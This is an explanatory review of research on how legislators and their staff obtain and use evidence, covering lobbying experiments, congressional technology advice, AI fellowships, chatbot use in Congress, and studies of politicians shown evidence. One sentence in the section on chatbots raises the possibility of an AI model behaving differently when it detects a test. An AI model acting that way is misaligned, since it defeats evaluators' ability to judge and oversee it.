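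Legislators with scientific training are obvious people for their colleagues to ask about AI. Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes a project by Anna Dulencin and Itzhak Yanovitzky that builds on this idea. They cite earlier research in which legislators educated in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) often championed evidence-informed policies and were trusted sources for colleagues. They planned to list all such state legislators, send them quarterly briefs on AI legislation, and track their sponsored bills and public statements.

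Tracking alone will not show whether the briefs had any effect, since a former engineer might well have sponsored AI bills without them. The researchers could test for an effect with Zelizer's method, by sending the briefs to a random half of the scientifically trained legislators and comparing what the colleagues closest to each half then do. His results also suggest a limit to the approach, because colleagues may follow a scientist only if they already share the scientist's politics.

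### When a lobbyist brings the research

In Zelizer's second round, besides the intern's briefings, some legislators received the same information from a lobbyist. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports this comparison and three experiments from a Northeastern legislature with high salaries, year-round sessions and many more staff. None of the four found that a lobbyist's information increased support.

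The lobbyist in the South was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and hosted a public-access television show where he interviewed its members. He was assigned 24 legislators and reported meeting 22 of them, discussing four bills with each. In the Northeast, the in-house lobbyist for a private college emailed legislators a one-page report on either student aid or building grants for colleges, both items in the state budget, and asked them to tweet their support. He did this again the next year and also mailed the report. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed legislators about student aid.

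| Experiment | Messenger and method | Legislators | Support in control group | Support in lobbied group | Effect in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| Northeast, 2016 | College lobbyist, email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| Northeast, 2017 | College lobbyist, email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
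| Northeast, 2018 | Trade association president, email | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Support means cosponsorship in the South and a supportive tweet in the Northeast. The estimated effects are adjusted for differences between bills, and the ranges are calculated from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues report. This calculation doesn't work for 2018 because nobody in either group tweeted. With 96 legislators contacted, a true response rate of up to about 3 percent could still have produced no tweets.

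Taken at face value, the ranges exclude effects as large as the 5 points from Zelizer's first briefings or the 12-point rise that Camp and colleagues cite from an earlier experiment, in which a lobbyist took legislators' aides out to dinner. But tweets were so rare that even a rise of a few points would have been a large proportional increase. In 2017, a rise of 2 points, which the data don't rule out, would have increased the number of supportive legislators by more than half.

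In the Northeastern experiments of 2016 and 2017, the lobbyist asked everyone to tweet, including the control group, but only the treated group received the research. The results therefore show that a page of facts added little to a lobbyist's request, but they don't measure the effect of the request itself.

### Messenger, method or chance

Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from lobbyists. Only the Southern experiment can directly support the claim about lobbyists, because both messengers there delivered the same material about the same sixteen bills in the same session. Timing and the prominence of the issue are therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the messengers, but the mix of bills might, because the lottery did not assign each bill to both messengers equally often.

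The experiment did not clearly find a difference between the intern and the lobbyist. Legislators supported 26.7 percent of the bills on which the intern had briefed them, more than 10 points above the control group, but by chance he had briefed them on two popular bills unusually often. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, his effect was 4.0 points, with a range from −2.1 to 10.1. The gap between intern and lobbyist was then about 5 points, give or take roughly 7. An experiment would need about four times as much data to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

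Cue-taking also complicates the comparison, because some legislators in the control group shared suites with members who had received a briefing. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Zelizer accounted for this influence in an analysis of legislators in shared suites. The lobbyist's estimated effect was 0.7 points, with a range from about −6 to 8, so the lobbyist could have been as persuasive as the intern was in the first year.

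The study also had only one person in each role. Zelizer gave the intern's briefings himself and had spent the previous session getting to know the members. The advocate arranged and held his meetings on his own, and may have presented the material differently. Even a clear gap might therefore have reflected the two men rather than their jobs. The data barely test whether a neutral messenger does better, though there are good reasons to expect it. An adviser willing to point out a flaw, as the first year's briefings did, gives legislators some reason to believe the praise, and Krehbiel's theory supports the same expectation.

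The method of delivery is a simpler explanation than distrust for the results of the Northeastern experiments. Zelizer met with nearly every legislator, while the college lobbyists relied mainly on email. In the trial by Purtle and colleagues, only about 3 percent of state legislators clicked through to a policy brief. If reading was as rare in the Northeast, hardly anyone had the chance to find the research persuasive. Some offices replied, and two aides wrote that their legislator had publicised support, but several replies were form letters. The 2018 email also competed with meetings that dozens of colleges were holding with legislators about the same programme, whereas nobody else was lobbying on the veterans' bills.

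The null results may not hold for lobbying in general, because all four experiments took place after the bills or budget items were largely complete and measured whether legislators at large would add their public support. They could not detect the help to existing allies that Hall and Deardorff describe. For example, a lobbyist could rewrite a clause with an ally in committee without gaining a cosponsor or a tweet. Camp and colleagues recognise this possibility, and a later trial that matched researchers with congressional offices comes closer to testing this kind of help.

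## Technical advice in the US Congress

Few legislators in the lobbying experiments had asked for the information they received. Congress has also paid for technical advice that its members could request. From 1972 to 1995, its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised it on new technologies. Since then, government auditors, outside researchers, fellows and companies have each done part of the OTA's work.

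### The Office of Technology Assessment

During the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge federal science programmes on the word of the people running them. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often relied on testimony from "the very scientists who will spend the money". The president had far more scientific advisers than Congress did, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, which compiles background research for members. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give early notice of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

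The head of a congressional committee would request a study from the OTA, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve it. The OTA's staff did the analysis with advice from a panel of outside experts. The full report went to the committee that had requested it, and every member of Congress could get a summary, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). The office produced about 750 items, or roughly 33 a year, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. When it closed, it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

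The arrangement gave both parties a stake in the office but also tied the OTA to subjects that a committee already cared about. Its second director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, wanted more independence and drew up his own list of priorities, from space technology to the effect of technology on inflation and employment. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Office of Technology Assessment* calls this truer to the original idea of an early warning. An office that waits for requests cannot warn of something no committee has noticed, but if it picks its own subjects, it may produce work that no committee wants.

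In 1995 a new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Critics argued mainly that the OTA duplicated work that other agencies, the National Academies and universities could do if Congress asked them to. They also called its reports expensive, sometimes biased, and too slow for the pace of legislation. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the OTA by funding it again. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out.

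Defenders of the OTA reply that its slow reports did change laws, and their best example is the Clean Air Act. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution during the debates of the 1980s and 1990s, then helped the House and Senate committees model the consequences of different provisions. This is good evidence that the committees used the OTA's work, but it doesn't show that the law would have been worse without it.

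The example weakens the complaint about speed. The drafters were helped partly by the report and partly by having people on call who understood the subject, much of which they had learned by writing the report. A study finished too late for one vote can still leave Congress with experts to consult before the next. A technology assessment office also doesn't have to be slow. Germany kept its equivalent, which published a parliamentary study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched.

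### The auditors' technology team

Most of the OTA's work eventually passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In 2002 Congress told the GAO to start assessing technology, but by 2019 it had produced only 16 assessments. That year the GAO set up a separate team for science and technology, which grew from 49 people to 157 by August 2023.

*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), testimony by the acting head of the GAO to a Senate subcommittee, lists 44 technology assessments completed or under way since 2019. Eight have AI in the title. Five of these cover its use in drug development, medical diagnosis, medical services, cybersecurity and the modelling of natural hazards. The other three cover how companies train generative AI, how they sell it, and how it affects people and the environment. The last of these comes closest to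 AI risk. GAO also writes two-page summaries, and it counted more than 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024. An aide who has to draft a bill within days can use a consultation, while a full assessment is more useful to a committee planning next year's work.

Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who used to work at the Congressional Research Service, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA. The GAO's budget has also been flat since 2024, and even with the increase it requested for 2027, the agency could pay for about 10 percent fewer staff than it had in late 2024. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that a modern OTA would cost closer to $100 million a year. He adds that it would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in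 the 1990s.

### Whom staff ask about science

A support agency can help only if staff consult it. For *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, Kirshenbaum (2024) interviewed 26 current and former senior congressional staffers in 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones, all of whom had drafted science legislation. She asked where they would look for information on PFAS (a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals), genetically modified organisms and climate change. Their answers were much the same for all three.

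Kirshenbaum ranked ten sources by how often and how favourably staffers mentioned them. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on the views of more than 140 people, including former members, staff, scientists and lobbyists. It describes what offices use each source for but does not rank them.

| Source | Rank in Kirshenbaum's interviews | Main uses in the Belfer Center study |
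|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | 1 | – |
| Committee staff | 2 | Judging technical claims, finding experts, deciding on legislation |
| The internet | 3 | – |
| Constituents | 4 | – |
| Staff colleagues | 5 | – |
| Government resources | 6 | Congressional Research Service: quick summaries, history of earlier bills |
| Industry lobbyists | 7 | Industry's view, training, influence on bills |
| Academic scientists | 8 | Education, training, influence |
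| Think tanks | 9 | Education, training, influence |
| Non-governmental organisations | 10 | Education, training, influence |

The staffers Kirshenbaum interviewed usually began with their party's position and then looked for evidence that fitted it, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. A Democratic aide recalled searching for experts who would support the party's line, and a Republican aide said that politics drove decisions more than evidence did. Party leaders ranked low in Kingdon's 1969 interviews. Kirshenbaum's interviews suggest that their influence has grown, but hers were about where staff look for information, while Kingdon's were about how members vote.

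Industry lobbyists are one place above academic scientists in Kirshenbaum's ranking. She stresses that staff prefer lobbyists, but a one-place difference means little with 26 interviews and a score that depends partly on her reading of people's tone. The reasons staff gave are more informative. More than half considered lobbyists an important source, because a good one knows the history of an issue, answers quickly and can say what deal an industry would accept. Staffers described academics as unfamiliar with how Congress works, and consulted them mainly when their university was in the member's state. Several people also said Republican staff distrust universities.

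Staffers with less than three years in Congress were the most likely to use the Congressional Research Service, the GAO and the internet, while the longest-serving relied on colleagues, committee staff and lobbyists. Senior staff seem to go to people they know, which may not include anyone at a support agency, even one that sends good memos. Trust doesn't explain the difference, since the Brennan Center cites research in which staff of both parties trusted the support agencies, and even the most ideological trusted them twice as much as outside groups that shared their views.

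One Democratic staffer said that visitors claim all day to have a crisis, and that "95% of the time they're not telling the truth". A researcher warning of a real emergency involving a new technology sounds at first like any other visitor.

Kirshenbaum, who once worked in the Senate, recruited people through her own contacts, and many said they would not have spoken to anyone else. This gave her unusual access, but people recruited through personal connections may be more likely to value them. The Belfer Center's sample has a different weakness, because it mixes people who use technical advice with people who supply it. Both studies nevertheless found that more information alone would not help much. Staff told the Belfer Center that the best outside material was short, timely, tailored to the reader and regular.

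### Matching researchers with offices

If staff rely on people they know, an organisation could try introducing them to researchers. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration does this for child and family policy. One of its staff first asks a congressional office what it plans to work on and what evidence it needs. The programme then finds researchers in that field, trains them in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, and sets up a meeting. Afterwards the researchers may summarise studies, speak at a briefing or comment on a bill's text. The ten offices in a pilot made 79 separate requests, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

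In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues report what they describe as the first randomised trial of such a programme in Congress. They recruited 96 congressional offices in 2019 and randomly assigned them to the programme or to a control group that received only publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to a conventional training course. To measure the effects, they surveyed staff before the programme and about six months later, and searched the offices' child and family bills for language about research.

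In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 contained such language. About 65 percent of all offices introduced at least one bill of this kind. Crowley and colleagues report that the share was 23 percent higher among offices in the programme. They most likely mean percentage points, which would put the two groups at about 77 and 54 percent, or about eleven offices apart. In that case the 95 percent range runs from roughly 4 to 43 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. If they mean a relative increase, the gap is only about 14 points, which a trial this small could not distinguish from chance. The groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

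This is closer to a change in action than anything in the email experiments, and it tests something like the help to willing legislators that Hall and Deardorff describe. Their theory would also predict that offices with free expert help take on more work. The content of the bills changed, but offices in the programme were no more likely to introduce a child or family bill. There was almost no room for an increase, because 92 percent of all the offices introduced at least one.

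The size of the change depends on what counts as research language. Crowley and colleagues counted references to scientific evidence and the results of statistical analyses, as well as calls for new studies. An office that learned how easily anyone can remove a watermark might delete the requirement from the bill on watermarking AI images, or keep it and add a clause ordering a federal study. The version with the study clause would count as using research, but the version without the requirement might not, even though the evidence changed it more.

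The survey results were also mixed. Staff in the programme valued research 7 percent more as a way to understand issues, which corresponds to Weiss's conceptual use. They did not value it detectably more for making specific decisions or defending positions already taken. Staff also knew which group they were in, and people who have just had helpful meetings with researchers may speak more kindly of research.

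The Brennan Center cites a study in which bills with research language were 2.2 times as likely to get out of committee as other bills and 82 percent more likely to become law. But capable offices with serious bills may be more likely both to cite research and to get their bills passed. If so, adding citations to a weak bill would not help it pass.

The offices in the trial had also agreed to take part, and child welfare has no industry with billions of dollars at stake. The results suggest that matching could work for AI policy, where many offices want help. They are weaker evidence about whether it would still work when companies are offering help to the same offices.

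### Forums, fellows and courses on AI

The Senate first tried to learn about AI in large groups. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the press and the public. At the first, technology executives, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, met with union and civil rights leaders. Later forums covered subjects such as elections, copyright and the workforce, and one was about AI risk, including what the organisers called doomsday scenarios. In their policy roadmap of May 2024, the organisers called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defence and left most questions of regulation to the committees.

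The forums got senators' attention, which the email trials show is hard to do, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell whether they changed anyone's beliefs. Their format was nearly the opposite of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration's. Many experts spoke to many senators about many topics at once, and no expert was assigned afterwards to help a particular office with a particular bill.

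By 2026, ordinary congressional offices had begun seeking advice on AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that aides now come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Several programmes try to meet this demand. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains existing congressional and administration staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, and Stanford University runs an annual AI course for congressional staff.

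Fellows have an advantage over visitors because they sit in the office. In the Belfer Center study, staff praised them as translators who could explain technical claims and check whether a proposal was realistic. If an aide drafts a watermarking clause that will not work, a fellow can tell the member the same day, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions without arranging a meeting. But most fellows leave when the fellowship ends, taking their knowledge with them, and critics object that some programmes have links to the technology industry. No trial has compared offices that received a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one, though a programme with more willing offices than fellows could easily run one by assigning fellows by lottery.

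Companies also give briefings, and Transformer reports that offices tend to rely on these when they lack technical knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The $48.5 million total is slightly more than the OTA's final annual budget in today's money, although much of Google's and Meta's lobbying concerned other subjects. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Some members arrange their own briefings, as Senator Bernie Sanders did in September 2026.

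### Chatbots as advisers

Kirshenbaum finished her interviews two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The internet ranked third among the sources used by the staffers she interviewed, and chatbots have since taken over part of that role. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), an investigation by Washington Post reporters, draws on interviews with more than two dozen members and staffers. Staff said they use chatbots to draft amendments, and one aide's subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up houses. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert.

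Access to AI tools depends on the chamber. The House allows ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. The Senate approved the first three in March 2026 and offered each employee a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini, as FedScoop reported. In April its cybersecurity staff were assessing about 40 other AI tools, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). By August the Senate had still not approved Claude. Its offices had advanced AI in ChatGPT and Gemini, but they could not officially use one of the leading systems they were debating how to regulate. Many aides are restricted more by their own employer than by the chamber. Each member sets the office's policy, and some have banned AI altogether, a representative of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation says in AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*.

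The rules on chatbots are loose. House staff may not give a chatbot constituents' personal details or let it finalise legislation, but most of those interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone whom either chamber had punished for breaking them. Staff also said that the tools sometimes invent bills. New aides may be less likely to notice than experienced ones, and according to Kirshenbaum they are more likely to start with an online search. The problem is probably worse in the states. In South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse uses AI to research policy and write legislation.

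Many members of Congress have little direct experience of AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had rarely or never used it. They included Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for much technology law, and the chairs of two Senate committees. The reporters chose whom to ask, so the count doesn't show how common such members are. Others use AI constantly, and Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

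Critics say that nobody can regulate a technology without using it. Pallone answered that people do not need to take heroin to know that the law should control it. Both have a point, because using a chatbot helps a member answer only some questions about it. In an hour, a member can learn how well it writes or how confidently it makes things up, and a member who last tried one two years ago will badly underestimate what chatbots can do now. But ordinary use reveals almost nothing about whether a model would behave differently when it detects a test, or help a skilled attacker break into a power company, so on those questions legislators need someone who has run the experiments.

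### Advice from the companies Congress regulates

Many of the people who have run those experiments work for AI companies, and Senator Bartlett's 1963 objection applies to relying on them. The Brennan Center illustrates the objection with a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built on the Mexican border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011 before the government cancelled it. Boeing testified to Congress in 2007 that the fence would use proven technology, although there were already signs of technical trouble. A neutral expert might have caught this, but so might a committee that examined the evidence more closely, so the case concerns oversight as much as expertise.

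Industry advice can mislead without containing any false statements. Nvidia employs excellent chip engineers, but it earns its money from selling chips, so Hammond expects its view of the rules on chip sales to reflect its revenue strategy. The companies that can afford permanent lobbyists are also the most likely to testify, which affects what committees hear about. Independent witnesses do not always solve this problem, because each party tends to invite its own. At a 2017 House hearing on climate change, the Republican majority called three witnesses who doubted the scientific consensus, and a Democratic aide said the minority responded by looking for "the loudest and most prolific person we can think of".

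The reply is that Congress has few other sources of technical expertise. AI companies pay salaries that no legislature can match, and they do much of the most advanced work. Refusing their advice would leave members worse informed, and excluding fellows with ties to the industry would rule out many qualified people. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good for Congress, particularly if some of the fellows stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Britain has partly taken this approach by exempting its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, from the usual limits on civil service pay.

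The argument that only companies have expertise is strongest for unpublished facts, such as how a new model performed in its developer's own safety tests. However many scientists Congress employs, it can get those facts only by asking the company or by passing a law that requires disclosure. The argument is weaker for the ability to judge what a company says. Kosar concedes that a support agency would not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but thinks it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator and can explain what a company has left out.

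## Studies of politicians shown evidence in Denmark, Brazil and the United States

Many of the congressional staffers Kirshenbaum interviewed said they looked for evidence that fitted their party's position, but interviews cannot show whether legislators dismiss evidence they dislike. Several groups of researchers have tested this by giving politicians evidence that some of them would like and others would not.

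### A table with one right answer

In November 2014 political scientists at Aarhus University in Denmark emailed a survey to all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 responded. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The researchers wanted to know whether politicians could read evidence correctly when it conflicted with their views, and they chose a long-running dispute in Danish politics over whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services. Councillors first gave their opinion on three statements about this, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from most in favour of private provision to most in favour of public provision.

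Later in the survey, about half the councillors saw invented figures on how satisfied parents were with two schools and had to say which school performed better. One version showed the figures in the table below, except for the last column.

| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| Private school | 47 | 9 | 84% |

The private school did better because a larger share of its parents were satisfied. (Baekgaard and colleagues give the public school's share as 75 percent, but it is 77 percent by their own figures.) But the public school had more than twice as many satisfied parents, so anyone who compares only the raw numbers will choose wrongly. In a second version, the researchers swapped the rows so that the public school did better. Some councillors saw the same figures for "School A" and "School B". Half of the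 sample did an equivalent task about road maintenance instead.

Without the public and private labels, 73 to 77 percent of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no detectable difference. Those views made a large difference when the labels were included. The next table gives the estimated share of correct answers at each end of the opinion scale, calculated from the published regression results.

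| Better performer in the figures | Most pro-private councillors | Most pro-public councillors |
|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% |
| Public school | 42% | 92% |
| Private road contractor | 89% | 38% |
| Public road provider | 61% | 85% |

Some of these groups did worse than chance, probably because people stop calculating once they have an answer they like. A councillor who favours private schools has no reason to work out a percentage after seeing 107 satisfied parents next to the word "private", but does check if the 107 is next to "public".

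The exact percentages are uncertain because each comparison rests on about 240 councillors, and the pattern for the public road provider could be due to chance. Some councillors may also have given their honest overall judgement of the schools instead of reporting what the figures showed. Someone who believes from experience that public schools are better need not abandon that belief because of a survey of 56 parents. Others may have seen the right answer but made a political point instead, since their answers had no consequences. Baekgaard and colleagues think motivated reasoning is more likely, because they told councillors to use only the figures provided. They measured how councillors read a table, not whether it changed their position on who should run schools.

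Political experience did not make the councillors less prone to this error. When the researchers gave the same survey to 1,006 Danish citizens two years later, prior views distorted their answers about as much. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* that American officials knew more facts than the public but were just as divided by party over them. Politicians may also resist attempts to reduce this bias more than the general public does, according to *Motivated reasoning and policy information*.

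### Five lines instead of one

Baekgaard and colleagues expected that more evidence would make an unwelcome answer harder to avoid. To test this, they showed all the councillors figures on patients recovering from injuries. For knee ligament injuries, one provider had 206 successes and 69 failures (75 percent successful), while the other had 106 successes and 21 failures (83 percent). Some councillors saw only these figures. Others also saw two or four lines of figures for different injuries, with each provider's success rate roughly the same as for knee ligament injuries, so the correct answer never changed.

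The extra lines widened the gap between the two sides. When the private provider did better, the gap grew from 28 percentage points with one line to 50 with five. The share of correct answers rose from 77 to 92 percent among the most pro-private councillors and fell from about 50 to 42 percent among the most pro-public, a drop that chance could explain. The wider gap therefore came mainly from improvement among councillors whose views matched the correct answer.

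This is weak support for the idea that evidence backfires. Baekgaard and colleagues made four comparisons between a longer table and the single line, and only one was statistically significant. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but they could not rule out chance. The extra lines also gave councillors more to read without adding an independent source. All five rows came from one invented dataset rather than from studies by different teams, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of long tables than about that of a scientific consensus.

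The Danish experiment also lasted only as long as a survey. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the Danish team, argue that clear evidence does change politicians' attitudes if it keeps coming, because few politicians can deny it for years and remain credible. That is plausible, but their experiment was too short to test it.

### Brazilian mayors and the price of a study

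A project in Brazil produced more encouraging results, although most of the politicians in it were not legislators. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments conducted at conferences for municipal officials. Brazilian mayors are executives. They negotiate the budget with the city council, but they control how the municipality spends it and can change much of what its staff do without a vote.

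The first experiment examined what 764 officials believed about early childhood development programmes. Nearly half were mayors and about a quarter were local legislators. The officials estimated how much such a programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real study, knowing only its location and number of participants.

Officials bought study results with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. Each had 100 tickets and stated the most they would give up for a result. A computer then drew a price at random, and the official bought the result at that price if it was within the limit. It was best to answer honestly, because too low a limit risked missing a result worth having and too high a limit risked overpaying. The average limit was 45 tickets, which Hjort and colleagues value at roughly $36. Officials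 offered about 9 percent more for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from Colombia and Jamaica than for American ones.

For 80 to 90 percent of officials the price was zero, so even those with little interest saw a result. On average, they then revised their estimates like this:

new estimate ≈ 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × study's result

An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read of a gain of 0.1 would then expect about 0.3. The researchers told participants that an extra year of high school in Brazil corresponds to a gain of 0.2. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but less than the difference in size justified. The Colombian study was eleven times the size of the Jamaican one, and they gave it less than twice the weight.

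Individual officials differed widely from the averages. About 28 percent did not change their estimates, and 15 percent moved away from the study's result. Some of this is due to rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. Hjort and colleagues also measured beliefs only minutes after the officials read the result.

In the Brazilian study, officials showed no sign of giving extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought. This is consistent with the Danish result, because expecting a result differs from wanting it. A mayor may expect a preschool programme to work well and not mind much if the gain is smaller than expected. A Danish councillor who had campaigned for private schools had more to lose from a table showing that the public school performed better.

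### Forty-five minutes on reminder letters

The second experiment measured whether mayors acted on evidence. In 2016 Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a session on raising tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor spent 45 minutes explaining that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several trials. In Peru, for example, simple letters raised compliance by 10 percent, and letters that also said most people pay on time raised it by 20 percent. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came, far more than respond to emailed policy briefs, but these mayors had already travelled to the convention to attend sessions.

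Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the mayors and their tax officials. About 32 percent of municipalities in the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 21. Most invited mayors did not attend, so roughly four extra municipalities used reminders for every 100 invitations. Tax officials, who had not attended and had less reason to please the researchers, gave almost the same answers as the mayors.

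The mayors may have acted on the research, or they may only have learned that reminder letters exist. A third of municipalities already used reminders, which makes the second explanation less likely. The session also had no effect on another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying, so it probably did more than remind mayors about tax collection. But Hjort and colleagues did not test a session that recommended the letters without citing research, which might have worked just as well. They could not observe whether tax receipts rose.

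Reminder letters were a nearly ideal policy for politicians to adopt because they cost little, bring in money, and no party opposes them. A mayor could order them after the convention, whereas an equally convinced legislator would have to persuade a majority of colleagues. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that some elected politicians will use research, but weaker evidence that legislatures will.

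### Telling American officials what experts agree on

Evidence changed officials' views in the United States even on subjects that divide the parties. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 state and local policymakers, including state legislators and their staff. He chose three expert findings with different political appeal. Public health experts had found that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, which suits Democrats. Economists had found that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing, which suits Republicans. Scientists had found that genetically modified foods are safe to eat, a subject on which the parties were closer together.

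A random half of the officials read one sentence stating the experts' conclusion. All the officials then estimated what share of experts held that view and gave their own position on the policy. The table shows the effects in points on a 0-to-100 scale. It also shows the gap between the parties among officials who had not read the sentence.

| | Change in estimated expert agreement | Change in position, towards the experts | Gap in position between parties |
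|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 10 | 4 | 29 |
| Genetically modified food | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Rent control | 14 | 9 | 29 |

The 4-point change on needle exchanges could be due to chance. On rent control, reading the sentence shifted officials' views by about half a step on a seven-point scale, less than a third of the distance between the parties. That is a reasonable effect for one sentence, but it would leave most officials on the side where they started. The change in estimated agreement is less impressive because officials had just read what the experts concluded.

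Lee concludes that officials moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited them, but a result in his online appendix complicates this. When he counted only whether officials sided with the economists on rent control, the share rose from 49 to 70 percent among Republicans and from 13 to 18 percent among Democrats. Many Democrats who moved may have gone from strong to mild support for rent control, which counts on the seven-point scale but not in this measure. Lee accepts that this result suggests some partisan resistance alongside a wish to be accurate. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found his published results "nearly perfectly replicable", so calculation errors are unlikely, but this does not show that other officials would respond the same way.

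The quality of the evidence also matters. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University and three colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials. Officials read either strong evidence for a policy, from several large studies, or weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence hardly changed it. This held for policies conservatives favour, such as stand-your-ground self-defence laws, and for those liberals favour, such as cash assistance.

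Bergan's team also found that strong evidence in favour of rent control raised support for it by more than a point. Lee had lowered support for the same policy by telling officials what economists had concluded. The two messages can both be true, because a policy can achieve one aim and fail at another. But in both experiments officials moved towards the position supported by what they had just read, so whoever selects the evidence has a good deal of influence over the result.

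### Two parties, two reading lists

In Washington, the parties mostly select different evidence. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing records, and in 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

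The parties also seldom cited the same papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, less than half of what Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. Differences in the issues each party works on explain only part of this. Even when they paired documents with nearly identical titles, the overlap remained small. In one pair about the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on how an increase affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents.

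The Danish councillors misread figures that everyone could see, but both think tanks could have read their evidence correctly. A higher minimum wage could raise the incomes of poorer households and also cause some workers to lose their jobs, and a legislator who relied on either document would know only part of this.

Citations in committee documents are an imperfect guide to what members think. Many of the citations in hearing records come from witnesses' written statements, and the party in control has the most say in who testifies. The gap between the parties was largest in hearing records, which suggests that the choice of witnesses explains some of it. Citations also don't show whether research shaped a decision or was used only symbolically, in Weiss's sense.

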